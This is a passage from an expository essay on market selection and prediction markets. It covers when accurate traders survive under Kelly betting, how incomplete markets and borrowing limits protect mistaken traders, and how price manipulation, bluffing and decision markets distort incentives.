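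Easley and colleagues measure regret in log wealth, against the best fixed way of splitting the money in hindsight. Both traders face the same benchmark, so it cancels when their wealth is compared:

ln(wealth of A / wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A + ln(starting ratio)

This is exact after every round. So a trader survives if and only if its regret stays within some constant of every rival's. Suppose one trader's regret is ln T after T rounds and another's is 2 ln T. Learning theorists would call both excellent. After 1,000 rounds, the second trader's regret averages only 0.014 a round, but if the two started with equal wealth, it now has a thousandth as much as the first.

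Even a trader who knows the true chance of rain has some regret, because the observed frequency of rain differs a little from that chance. Easley and colleagues show that this expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2 for S states, or 0.5 in the rain market. The Bayesian with three equally likely models has an expected regret at most ln 3 higher, or about 1.6 in total, however long the market runs. The best no-regret algorithms for this problem guarantee regret of order ln T. If their regret does keep growing, their share of the money shrinks toward zero when they trade against this Bayesian. In a simulation with a true chance of 70%, the Bayesian drove out a standard no-regret algorithm called UCB, though both considered the same three models.

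A Bayesian with a smooth prior over every possible chance of rain has more to learn than the Bayesian with three models, so its regret is about ½ ln T and its relative wealth vanishes too. After a million rounds it has roughly a thousandth of its initial relative wealth, even though its forecasts are typically within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth. Vanishing wealth can therefore be a very poor sign of how useful a heuristic's forecasts are.

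### How small mistakes ruin a Bayesian

The Bayesian trader with three models survives only because one of the models is exactly right. If none were, it would converge to the closest one and lose a little in every later round. Its regret would then grow in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner would eventually take its money.

This can take a long time. Easley and colleagues show that an error of ε in the Bayesian's probability adds at least 2ε² to its regret each round, which is 0.0002 for an error of one percentage point. The table uses their formula to show how long such a Bayesian could expect to keep more than half the wealth, in the case most favourable to it.

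| Rival's regret after T rounds | Rounds before the Bayesian falls behind | Limit on growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, constant | about 5,500 | 1/ε² |
| ln T | about 52,000 | 1/ε³ |
| √T | about 25 million | 1/ε⁴ |

In one of their simulations, the true chance was 70%. The Bayesian's closest model was 80%, while UCB had the correct model among its options. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of the million-round run, UCB held almost all the wealth almost all the time. A market of heuristics that runs for only a few thousand rounds may well end before the better learner wins.

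Noise in the updating can also ruin a Bayesian trader with the correct model. Easley and colleagues considered a trader who randomly gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight, and makes the opposite error in weighting its earlier beliefs. The errors average zero but do not cancel, because they multiply. With 10% noise, two opposite errors multiply the influence of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99. Old evidence therefore keeps fading, so the trader's beliefs never settle and its regret again grows in proportion to time.

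The theorem gives no rate, and the size of the noise probably matters a lot in practice. Old evidence typically loses half its influence in about 140 rounds with 10% noise and about 14,000 rounds with 1% noise, so the lower noise leaves far more evidence to keep the trader near the correct model.

### Two ways to make a Bayesian more robust

A standard Bayesian also adapts slowly when the world changes. Suppose the chance of rain is 75% for 10,000 days and then drops to 25%. A Bayesian with only two models, one that always gives rain a 75% chance and one that always gives it 25%, starts the new period almost certain of the first. It takes roughly another 10,000 days to consider the two equally likely, and until then it usually gives rain more than a 50% chance.

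The first method that Easley and colleagues propose keeps every model's weight from becoming too small to recover. After the ordinary Bayesian update in round t, the trader adds 1/t² to each model's weight and rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the example, the 25% model still has a weight of at least about one in 200 million after 10,000 days, so it can catch up in about 35 days. The additions shrink fast enough that the total loss they cause stays finite. With high probability, regret is bounded by a constant if the probabilities never change. If there are n periods with different probabilities, regret is of order n ln T relative to a rival who knows all the periods in advance. The method works only if the trader's models include the correct one for each period.

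Their second method protects a trader whose prior may omit the correct model. The trader bets as a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret algorithm on the same data, and switches permanently to the algorithm if the Bayesian falls too far behind. The deficit that triggers the switch grows slightly faster than √t, to allow for bad luck. If the correct model is in the prior, the chance of a mistaken switch within T rounds is at most 1/T, and expected regret stays bounded by a constant. Otherwise, the trader's regret exceeds the algorithm's by at most roughly √T. This excess stops growing after the switch, so the trader's wealth remains a fixed fraction of what the algorithm alone would have earned.

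A market with both the Bayesian and the no-regret algorithm as Kelly bettors would achieve something similar without a switching rule. If the two start with equal wealth, the regret bound for Kelly markets ensures that the price's total log loss is at most ln 2 more than the better bettor's. A designer who cares about the price rather than any particular heuristic may therefore not need the second method.

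### Growing economies and rare events

Blume and Easley's theorem can fail if total resources grow without limit. Consider traders with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion γ, where γ = 1 is logarithmic utility. If resources grow at a rate g, Blume and Easley calculate that the survival index becomes:

s = ln β − I + (1 − γ)g

Suppose two equally patient traders live in an economy that grows by 2% a round, and the true chance of rain is still 60%. The correct trader has γ = 3, so growth lowers its index by 0.04. The trader who believes 50% has γ = 1, so growth doesn't affect its index, and its error lowers its index by only 0.02. The trader with the wrong belief therefore ends up with the money. This happens because a trader with a high γ wants to consume similar amounts at every date, so when it expects to be richer later, it spends more now and saves less. The same thing happens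 in an economy with no uncertainty, so risk is not really the cause.

Irrational traders can also have a significant effect on prices even when their wealth becomes negligible, as *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) found. This is easiest to see with rare events. Suppose a flood has a true chance of 1 in 10,000, and a trader with 1% of the wealth in a Kelly market gives it a 10% chance. A contract that pays $1 if there is a flood then has a price of about 0.11 cents, which is 11 times too high, because the accurate traders stake so little on floods.

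In a Kelly market, a mistaken trader's influence on prices disappears as the trader's share of wealth goes to zero. In some economies where traders consume only at the end, that influence can last forever if the mistaken traders are overconfident about extremely unlikely events. Low prices for rare events may therefore be wrong even when accurate traders hold most of the money. In *Market selection* (2017), Kogan and Ross later worked out separate general conditions for survival and for influence on prices.

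### When mistaken traders save more

Standard utility functions use one number for both a trader's dislike of risk and its reluctance to shift consumption between dates. Recursive preferences separate the two. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, proved that the trader with less accurate beliefs can then survive or even take over, and that this does not require total resources to grow. It happens for a broad range of plausible preferences in which risk aversion exceeds reluctance to shift consumption.

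The result comes from how betting, risk-sharing and saving interact. For example, an optimist who expects high returns may save more, and the extra saving can outweigh the losses from bad bets. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis as a description of people, who may well have preferences that produce this result. It matters less for a market of programs, where the designer decides how much each heuristic bets and whether it can withdraw money.

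### Accurate prices after accurate traders vanish

A market's prices can become accurate even if its accurate traders don't survive. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes a complete market where correct traders vanish and the price still converges to the truth.

An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Traders bet on the colour of the next ball. The skilled traders see the contents of the urn before each draw, so they always know the true probability. The unskilled traders each have a fixed belief about the chance of red, and together their beliefs cover every value between 0% and 100%. Each of these beliefs is wrong, because the true chance changes with every draw.

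The fraction of red balls gradually settles at a value nobody can know in advance. If it settles at 37%, the unskilled trader who always believed 37% looks skilled in hindsight, and there is such a trader for every possible fraction. Massari calls these traders lucky because, in advance, their beliefs had no chance of being right. Together, the unskilled traders behave like a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all possible fractions, and that Bayesian's forecast is exactly the true probability for this urn.

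The two groups are therefore equally accurate as groups, so which one wins depends on how much their members save. If γ is below 1, each unskilled trader saves more to exploit contracts it thinks are mispriced, and the skilled group's consumption shrinks toward zero relative to the unskilled group's. When γ is ½, it shrinks roughly as 1/√t. With logarithmic utility, neither group gains on the other.

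The price still becomes accurate because the money goes to traders whose beliefs are close to 37%, and because one more ball hardly changes the urn after thousands of draws. Massari proves more generally that if all traders are equally patient and a group with positive wealth starts out with correct beliefs, prices for bets on the next round eventually reflect correct beliefs, whether or not that group survives.

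A real market has a finite number of traders, so the unskilled trader who happens to be closest to the truth is usually still a little off. With one unskilled trader at each whole percentage, the closest belief could be wrong by half a percentage point. Near 50%, that error reduces log wealth by only about 0.00005 a round. The skilled traders would eventually win, but it could take tens of thousands of rounds, and the price would have been close to the truth long before then.

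## What happens when some bets cannot be placed?

In a complete market, a trader who knows something the price doesn't reflect can always place a bet that profits from it. Real markets are incomplete, because they have far fewer contracts than there are possible states of the world. An accurate trader may be unable to bet on the one point it is right about, and wealth can depend on something other than accuracy, such as how much each trader saves.

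### How a mistaken trader can save its way to the top

In 2006, Blume and Easley gave examples of incomplete markets where the trader with correct beliefs vanishes. Their 2008 survey includes a simpler version, in which two traders can buy only one asset. Every dollar invested in it becomes $2 by the next round. One trader correctly expects $2, while the other is an optimist who always expects $3. There is no contract on what the asset will return, so the traders can't bet on their disagreement and can only choose how much to save.

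Both have the same discount factor β, about 0.35, and the same coefficient of relative risk aversion γ, which is ½. Neither has any income after the start. A trader who expects a certain return of R on each dollar does best by saving this fraction of its wealth:

β^(1/γ) × R^((1 − γ)/γ)

With these values, the fraction is R/8, so the correct trader saves 25% of its wealth each round and the optimist saves 37.5%. If each starts with $100, their wealth changes as follows.

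| | Expected return per dollar | Saved in first round | Wealth after one round | Wealth after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trader | $2 | $25.00 | $50 | $0.10 |
| Optimist | $3 | $37.50 | $75 | $5.63 |

The optimist expected $112.50 after the first round and got only $75, but that is still more than the correct trader has. Both are running down their savings, and the optimist does so more slowly. After ten rounds the correct trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth. (A third trader, who supplies the asset and also knows its true return, survives.)

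The optimist wins because it overestimates the return on saving and so saves more. This depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, where γ = 1, both traders would save the same fraction and neither would gain on the other. If γ were 2, the optimist would save less than the correct trader, and a pessimist would save more than either. So utility functions can determine the outcome here, although they don't affect who survives in a complete market with bounded resources.

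Now suppose someone offers a contract that pays $1 if the asset returns $3. The optimist would buy it from the correct trader and lose the stake every round. According to Blume and Easley, in a version of the example where the traders' beliefs overlap, such a contract completes the market and the optimist vanishes. They admit that the example is contrived, but it refutes the claim that markets always select for accuracy.

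### Correct beliefs are not enough

This example depends on the optimist's error. If the optimist had correct beliefs, everyone would agree about the return and the missing contract wouldn't matter. But *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) describes an economy where a trader vanishes even though nobody is mistaken.

One of their traders earns a random income every round. The other has logarithmic utility, receives its whole income at the start and lives on its savings. The only asset pays more when the first trader's income is high. Both traders know the true probabilities and are equally patient, so both would survive in a complete market. In this market, the asset's compounded return is too low to replace what the second trader spends. If the first trader's income is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and its γ is 2, their formulas imply that the second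 trader's consumption eventually shrinks by an average of about 6% a round. Its consumption would still shrink toward zero if its discount factor were 5% higher than the first trader's. A difference in accuracy cannot explain this, because both traders' beliefs are correct.

Beker and Chattopadhyay also proved a general theorem about two equally patient traders with a single short-lived asset. If the gaps in the market keep mattering and the traders' beliefs don't drift too far apart, either one trader vanishes or both traders' consumption comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. They showed that in most economies where incomes and payoffs depend only on the current state, a trader whose income never falls below some positive amount does not vanish, even if it is impatient or has wrong beliefs.

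### Why restricting bets might still be a good idea

Some economists think missing markets can make traders better off. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a town where everyone supports renovating a pedestrian mall. Half the residents want more tourists and think the renovation will attract them. The other half want a pleasanter town centre and think no tourists will come. Half the town will be disappointed either way. Similarly, when people with different beliefs bet against each other, both expect to gain and at least one is wrong.

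In a simulation, a fair coin decides each round which of two traders earns 2/3 and which earns 1/3. The first trader knows the coin is fair, while the second thinks its own chance of earning 1/3 is 55%. The table shows how the second trader does, on average, over 100 rounds.

| | Complete market | Only a risk-free bond |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption at the start | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Consumption after 100 rounds | 0.432 | 0.526 |
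| Financial wealth after 100 rounds | −1.52 | 0.88 |

In the complete market, the mistaken trader bets on its own bad luck and loses. When it can trade only the bond, it saves for bad times that come less often than it expects, and it grows richer. This is the savings effect again, and here the pessimist is the saver because γ is 2. Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, report that missing contracts also change which way wealth moves between an informed trader and one who is still learning.

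Blume and colleagues then compared the markets by the welfare of the worse-off trader, under the least favourable combination of beliefs and true probabilities between 45% and 55%. The bond-only market was better by the equivalent of a permanent 22% rise in consumption. But the complete market did better when the coin was fair and beliefs were within one percentage point of the truth.

This argument is about people's welfare, not the accuracy of prices. A designer who only wants good probabilities from a market of programs has no reason to protect a mistaken program from losing money.

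### Limits on short selling and borrowing

Short selling means selling a contract one doesn't own and promising to pay if the event happens. A ban on short selling matters when an exchange offers only a contract on rain. If the exchange also offers a contract on dry weather, the ban makes little difference, because traders can bet against rain by buying the dry contract.

Suppose three Kelly bettors have $100 each and put the chance of rain at 30%, 50% and 70%. An operator puts 42 rain contracts on sale. If short selling is allowed, the price is about 47 cents. If it is banned, the price is 60 cents. At that price the 70% bettor buys all 42 contracts, while the other two would like to sell 167 between them but have none to sell. The price therefore reflects only the most optimistic bettor's opinion.

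If the true chance is 30%, the accurate rule earns nothing from being accurate. The price eventually comes down, but only as the 70% rule loses its money, at an average of about 14% a day at first. If new optimistic rules kept entering the market with fresh money, the price could stay too high indefinitely.

Limits on borrowing can also protect mistaken traders. In the coin economy, Blume and colleagues compared a loose limit of 16 years of average income with a strict limit of two years of average income. Over a long simulation, the mistaken trader's consumption averaged 0.28 under the loose limit and 0.48 under the strict one, almost as much as the other trader's. Bond prices were higher under the strict limit, and the logarithm of the price varied about four times as much.

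A bond market is only an analogy for a prediction market, because a bond price isn't a probability. In a prediction market, a cap on losses would probably leave mistaken traders with more money, and so more influence on the price.

### Money locked up for years

Suppose a contract costs 15 cents and pays $1 if some event happens within five years, while a savings account pays 4% a year. A trader who knows the event won't happen could buy the opposite contract for 85 cents and collect $1 in five years. But 85 cents in the savings account would grow to $1.03, so the trader has no reason to correct the price.

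Betting against the impossible event beats the savings account only if the event's price is above about 18 cents. For a contract that settles in ten years, the threshold is 32 cents. Likely events can be underpriced for the same reason, since no one has a reason to buy a five-year contract on a certain event until its price falls below 82 cents. If an event's true chance is 50%, a trader who cares only about expected profit would not trade at any price between 41 and 59 cents.

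These figures come from simple arithmetic, not from a theorem about selection, and apply to an exchange that pays no interest on stakes. If it paid 4%, the gap would disappear.

Programs in a simulated market may have other bets to make with their money, even though they have no savings account where it could earn interest. Suppose one heuristic earns 1% a day on questions that settle daily, and another doubles its money once a year on a question that settles annually. If both start with $100, after a year the first has about $3,800 and the second has $200. If they share a market, the first heuristic will dominate the price of the next annual question, even if it has no relevant information. Contracts that never settle, such as those on some mathematical statements, raise a harder version of this problem.

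### Missing combinations

A market can have accurate prices for two events but no information about how often they happen together. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and those are also the only windy days. A contract on rain and a contract on wind each cost 50 cents, so both prices are calibrated. Someone who wants the chance of rain and wind on the same day might multiply the two prices and get 25%, when the true chance is 50%.

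A heuristic that encodes the connection can't profit from it, because 50 cents is the right price for each contract. If someone opened a storm contract at 25 cents, a Kelly bettor using the connection would initially increase its wealth by about 15% a day on average.

A trader can sometimes make up for a missing contract by betting in sequence. If the rain contract settles in the morning and the wind contract trades until noon, the trader can wait to see whether it rains and then bet on the wind. This doesn't work when both contracts settle at once. Opening a contract for every combination is also impractical, because 20 yes-or-no events have over a million joint outcomes.

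Prices and trades in such a market can't show who understands the connection. A heuristic that treats rain and wind as independent will also decline to bet at 50 cents. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) proves a general version of this point. Suppose the available assets repeatedly fail to cover every state, and no trader's probabilities get too close to zero. Then any surviving trader could have made the same trades at the same prices with beliefs that never converge to the truth. Beker and Chattopadhyay call an earlier version of the construction degenerate, because it changes beliefs without changing demand. That is still a problem for a forecasting system, because someone may later need the probabilities that no trade has tested.

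Coury and Sciubba also found that mistaken survivors can affect prices. They started with two identical traders who had no reason to trade, then made one of them less patient and changed its beliefs so that the two still had no reason to trade. Both traders live on their own incomes, so both survive, but prices would change if the mistaken trader learned the truth.

In *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019), some traders can bet on finer distinctions between events than others can. In the main model, where traders place all their bets at the start, those with correct beliefs always survive. A trader with worse beliefs can survive too, if the better-informed traders can't bet on the same distinctions.

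### Questions a learning system never asks

These theorems describe economies. The savings example has no direct counterpart among heuristics that never withdraw money, but missing contracts do, because a learning system can reward a heuristic only for its answers to questions the system includes.

Suppose a system takes bets only on rain, and the chance of rain is 70% on some days and 30% on the others, equally often. A weather rule always gives the correct chance for the day. A storm rule always gives rain a 50% chance, but it also correctly predicts that wind and rain occur together. Both rules use Kelly betting. After 100 days, the storm rule's wealth relative to the weather rule's has typically fallen by a factor of about 3,700.

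The questions now switch from rain to storms. The weather rule assumes that wind is independent of rain and has a 50% chance, so it gives storms a 35% chance when the true chance is 70%, and 15% when it is 30%. The storm rule gives 50% every day, which is better on average, so it starts to gain on the weather rule. But it needs about another 100 days to catch up, and for most of that time the price is only about half the true chance of a storm.

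The storm rule lost its influence because it had to bet on rain. If it could have abstained, it would have kept its money without earning more, and its share of the total would have stayed the same. Its share would still have shrunk if the designer had charged for computing time or paid other heuristics from outside the market. So a heuristic with unused knowledge doesn't automatically lose influence, but it easily can.

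Asking more questions is also risky. Guerdjikova and Quiggin proved that a trader that gains access to new bets almost surely vanishes unless its beliefs about them are at least as accurate as those of the traders who already had access. By analogy, the heuristic that best forecasts rain could lose all its money on a new question about earthquakes, and its forecasts would then stop influencing the rain price. A designer could prevent this by giving each heuristic a separate budget for each subject, but success in one subject would then give it no extra influence in related ones.

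## Can a trader profit by pushing the price away from the truth?

Pushing the price away from the true probability loses money on average. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% and an LMSR market with b = 100 has the price at 60 cents. A trader who buys until the price reaches 80 cents expects to lose $10.46, which is 100 times the relative entropy of 80% from the true 60%. The next trader who knows the true chance can expect to earn the same $10.46 by selling until the price is back at 60 cents.

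A trader will push the price away from the truth only if it can recover the loss elsewhere. The false price might benefit it outside the market, or let it profit later from traders it has misled. The trader might also be able to change the event it has bet on. If someone uses the prices to choose between options, the trader might steer the choice towards one on which it expects to make money.

### When a false price is worth paying for

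Before the 1999 state elections in Berlin, a political party emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts in a prediction market, hoping to influence voters. The price moved, but only temporarily. Companies can create similar incentives. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy let employees trade contracts on new technology ideas and funded the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days, which gave employees a reason to buy contracts on their own ideas.

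Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that traders who try to manipulate the price can make it more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. If the manipulator always wanted a price 20 points too high, the others would allow for it, so the average target has no effect on the price. Only the unpredictable part of the target affects the price, and it gives informed traders a chance to make money.

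Suppose it costs $5 to find out the true chance of rain. Nobody will pay if the price is usually right. But if manipulators often push the price as far as they did in the opening example, a trader who pays $5 can expect to earn $10.46. More traders then study the weather, and they correct honest mistakes as well as manipulation. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with what a contract is worth. He says that a market where almost anyone can trade should become more accurate as more rich manipulators are known to be interested in it.

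The argument works only if other traders can discover the truth and afford to bet on it. The 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, assumed risk-neutral traders, who will take any bet with a positive expected profit. Kelly bettors stake only part of their wealth, so a rich enough manipulator can hold the price away from the truth for some time.

In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) studied a manipulator with information that nobody else has. In their example, a government agency uses a market's forecast of flu activity to decide how many vaccines to buy, and a vaccine maker trades in the market. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the company's private data put the chance of a widespread outbreak at either 60% or 40%. The company trades first, in an LMSR market with b = 100, and then a second trader with no data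 sets the final price. If the true chance is 40% but the second trader believes it is 60%, the company gains $15 from extra sales.

The second trader can't trust a price of 60 cents, because moving the price there when the true chance is 40% would cost the company only $8.11 in the market and earn it $15 outside. But the company can regain trust by overpaying. When its data are favourable, it pushes the price to about 67 cents, which costs it an expected $1.01 more than stopping at 60 cents. The same move would cost about $15 if its data were unfavourable, wiping out the outside gain. The second trader can therefore infer from the higher price that the data are favourable, and moves the price back to 60 cents.

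Chen and colleagues prove that equilibria like this exist in many cases if everyone knows about the outside payoff. But there are also equilibria in which the company places the same bet whatever its data, so the bet reveals nothing about the data. If the second trader is unsure whether the company has an outside payoff, and that payoff is large enough, no equilibrium fully reveals the data.

So uncertainty about the manipulator helps in Hanson and Oprea's model and hurts in this one. The models differ in who can find out the truth. Manipulation is probably least dangerous on questions that other traders can investigate for themselves.

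A simple forecasting rule has no outside interest in the price, but a person who does could add a heuristic to a market of programs and keep giving it money. Suppose it rains on 60% of days. A rule that always gives rain a 60% chance has half the wealth, and a manipulator that always bets as if the chance were 90% has the other half. Both use Kelly betting, so the price starts at 75 cents. Without more money, the manipulator's share of the wealth typically falls to about 0.2% within 20 days. However long the market runs, the market's total log loss exceeds the honest rule's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. But if the outsider tops up the manipulator every night so that it always has half the wealth, the price stays at 75 cents. The market's log loss then exceeds the honest rule's by an average of 0.054 a day, and the total excess passes 0.69 in about two weeks. A designer can therefore limit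 the damage by refusing outside money.

### Experiments with false bets

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. He compared each horse with a control horse that had similar odds. His bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The results suggest that some bettors took the bets as information and others did not, and that their reactions roughly offset each other.

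In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter reported a laboratory experiment in which traders received different private information about an asset's value. In one version, half of the traders also earned more if the median trading price was higher. According to Chen and colleagues, these traders tried to raise the price but did not make it less accurate, because the others were willing to trade at lower prices. Everyone knew there were manipulators, but not who they were. The experiment favoured accuracy in one respect, because half of the traders had private information and no reason to mislead anyone.

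A much larger field experiment found that false bets can affect prices for months. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) bet on 817 questions on Manifold, a site where users trade in its own currency. At the time, users could convert that currency into donations to charity. In each market, Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five or do nothing. The table shows the gap between the average prices of the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down, adjusted for starting prices.

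| Time since the bet | Gap in average price |
|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

These were mostly small markets, with an average of 27 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. After a week, the gap was 6.7 points in markets with at least the median number of traders and 8.3 points in the rest. It was 5.3 points for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and 7.7 points for other questions. Both differences fit their theory, but neither is significant at the 5% level. In a follow-up, they moved prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72 a market. The gap shrank over the next six days but did not disappear.

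They explain the slow recovery with a model of traders who disagree and have limited money. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, a push from 50 to 55 cents wore off by only about 40%. The price recovered further when there were more traders or when they initially agreed more. It recovered less when traders gave the price more weight in forming their beliefs, and not at all when they took the price as their belief. This is a drawback of deferring to the price, which in the rain market helped stop the price from settling on one wrong rule. Agreement may also explain why Camerer's bets had so little effect, because people who bet on horses every week may broadly agree on what the odds should be.

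The damage to accuracy was small. If the Manifold prices were calibrated before the experiment, an error of 3.7 points after a week, about half the gap, would add about 0.0014 to the Brier score. But Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and they think a manipulator who bet repeatedly could do more damage.

Even a market that nobody manipulates can lose its usefulness if people suspect manipulation. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and mistrust in prediction markets* (2022), suspicion alone led managers to distrust prices and choose worse policies.

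### Bluffing now to profit later

A trader with no outside interests may still place a misleading bet if it can trade again before the market closes. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) shows this with two coins. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other, and a contract pays $1 if both show heads. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. With fair coins, the price starts at 25 cents.

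Suppose Alice's coin shows tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. An honest trader would sell until the price was zero. Alice could instead buy until the price reaches 50 cents, as if she had heads. If Bob believes her and has heads himself, he will buy until the price is $1, and Alice can then sell to him at a large profit. Bob therefore shouldn't always believe her.

Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a version in which Alice's first bet must either be honest or imitate the bet she would make with heads. With fair coins, their formula implies that she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this by stopping at a price of 75 cents when he has heads and Alice appears to have heads too. The table shows Alice's profits when she has tails, in an LMSR market with b = 100.

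| | First trade | Last trade if Bob has heads | Last trade if Bob has tails | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $28.77 | $0 | $0 | $28.77 |
| Bluff | −$40.55 | $138.63 | $0 | $28.77 |

Alice is willing to mix bluffing and honesty because they pay equally well. The final price is always correct because she has no reason to bluff on her last trade. But a price of 50 cents after her first trade is miscalibrated, because both coins show heads in only 37.5% of the cases where she sets that price. It would mislead someone who read it then, but not Bob, who knows her strategy.

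Whether a trader can profit by bluffing depends on how the traders' information is related. Suppose the question is whether a factory used good materials, and each trader has bought one of its products. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and a 10% chance if they were bad. For a given quality of materials, each product breaks independently of the others. Chen and colleagues prove that when the traders' information is independent in this way, honest betting is the only equilibrium.

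Alice's last trade brings the price to the value justified by everything both traders know, so their combined expected profit is fixed, and Alice does best by leaving Bob as little of it as possible. In the factory example, she does this by revealing her information, because Bob's observation adds less once the price reflects hers. With the coins, revealing her information can make his more valuable. If he learns that she has heads, he can work out the outcome from his own coin.

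With more rounds, the coin traders have more chances to bluff. Chen and colleagues show that if trading can go on forever and the traders' information is independent, as with the coins, no equilibrium reveals all of that information in a finite number of trades. They propose paying less for later trades, which reduces the reward for bluffing first and profiting later. In every equilibrium of this discounted market, the price converges exponentially fast to the value justified by all the traders' information.

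Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that for a large class of contracts he calls separable, the price converges to that value by the end of trading in every equilibrium, even without discounting. Any contract that pays $1 in exactly one state of the world is separable, including the contract on two heads. In his models, bluffing can therefore delay the right price for these contracts but can't prevent it.

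The prices of other contracts may never become correct. Suppose the contract pays $1 if the two coins match. Alice and Bob each think the chance of a match is 50%, whatever they see. At a price of 50 cents, neither has any reason to trade, even though together they know the answer. This stalemate occurs only if the coins are perfectly fair, but Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) show that small changes in traders' private information can also make a separable contract non-separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that even separable contracts can fail if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. The market maker's opening price can then affect how much information the final price contains, which they confirmed in an experiment.

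The barometer rule cannot plan a bluff, because it takes no account of how other traders will react to its bets. To bluff, a program would need to look ahead several trades, or happen to follow a pattern that works like a bluff and gain wealth from it. It could easily profit at the expense of rules that buy when prices rise. A designer can prevent bluffing by having all the heuristics bet at the same time, and only once, on each question, as in the Kelly market.

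### Changing the event

A trader that can change an event can make its own bet win. Suppose an employee knows that a product has an 80% chance of launching on time, and the company pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast. An honest forecast of 80% earns an average of $84. An employee who forecasts 0% and then secretly delays the launch earns $100 for a perfectly accurate forecast, but the company would have been better off without it.

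Peng Shi and colleagues worked out which payment rules reward honest forecasts without encouraging harmful actions. In this example, the company could deduct $100 from the payment whenever the launch is late. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still earns the most on average. The honest employee now earns an average of $64, and the saboteur earns nothing.

But if keeping the project on schedule took more than $64 worth of effort, the employee would still prefer to let it slip. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) points out that earlier models ignored differences in cost between such actions, and analyses a market where two traders can each take costly actions that affect the event.

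Heuristics can influence events even if they aren't designed to, because people may act on the price. Suppose a market forecasts each week whether a different bank will fail. If the price is above 50 cents, worried customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails 10% of the time. One Kelly bettor always puts the chance of failure at 90%, and another always puts it at 10%. If the first has 60% of the wealth, the price is 58 cents, so most banks fail and the first bettor grows richer. If the first has only 40%, the price is 42 cents, so most banks survive and the second bettor grows richer.

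In either case, the richer bettor is likely to end up with almost all the money, and the price becomes calibrated. But nine times as many banks fail in one case as in the other. A designer can't use calibration tests to determine which case is better, because the tests compare the price only with what happened, not with what would have happened at a different price.

### Markets that choose between options

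In a decision market, someone uses the prices to choose what to do. Chen and Kash (2011) give the example of a television network that has room for only one of two new shows and asks experts how likely each is to draw ten million viewers. The network can never observe how the rejected show would have done, so it has to cancel the bets on that show and refund the money. An expert can therefore bet against their own beliefs about a show without losing money, as long as the network doesn't air it.

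Suppose the network runs an LMSR market with b = 100 for each show and airs the one with the higher price. Both prices start at 60 cents. An expert knows that show X has an 80% chance of success and show Y has a 10% chance.

| | True chance | Price after honest bets | Price after false bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show X | 80% | 80¢ | 5¢ |
| Show Y | 10% | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| Show aired | | X | Y |
| Expert's expected profit | | $9.15 | $55.07 |

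The expert earns more from show Y because Y's opening price was further from the truth. The expert can collect that profit only if the network airs Y, so the expert pushes the price of X down to 5 cents. The final price of Y is correct, and the false bets on X cost nothing because the network refunds them. Apart from these bets, the expert doesn't care which show airs, so the incentive to misprice X comes entirely from the market.

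Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if the decision maker always chooses the option with the highest reported chance of success, no scoring rule makes it strictly best to report honestly about every option.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) repairs the incentives by having the decision maker choose at random, giving every option some chance. Suppose the network airs the show with the higher price 95% of the time and the other show 5% of the time. It also divides each trader's profit or loss on the chosen show by the probability of choosing that show. Profits and losses on the less likely show are therefore multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets its 5% chance of being chosen. The expert's honest bets now have an expected profit of $9.15 on X and $55.07 on Y, whichever show has the higher price. The false bets on X have an expected loss of $181.49,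 so the expert does best by being honest about both.

The drawback is that the network sometimes airs the worse show. With honest bets, its chance of success falls from 80% to 76.5%. Its largest possible loss on bets about Y also rises from about $92 to about $1,833, because it has to multiply them by 20 if it airs Y. If it chose the worse show only 1% of the time, its chance of success would fall less, but it would have to multiply those bets by 100. For some decisions, such as whether to approve a dangerous drug, even a small chance of deliberately making the worse choice may be unacceptable.

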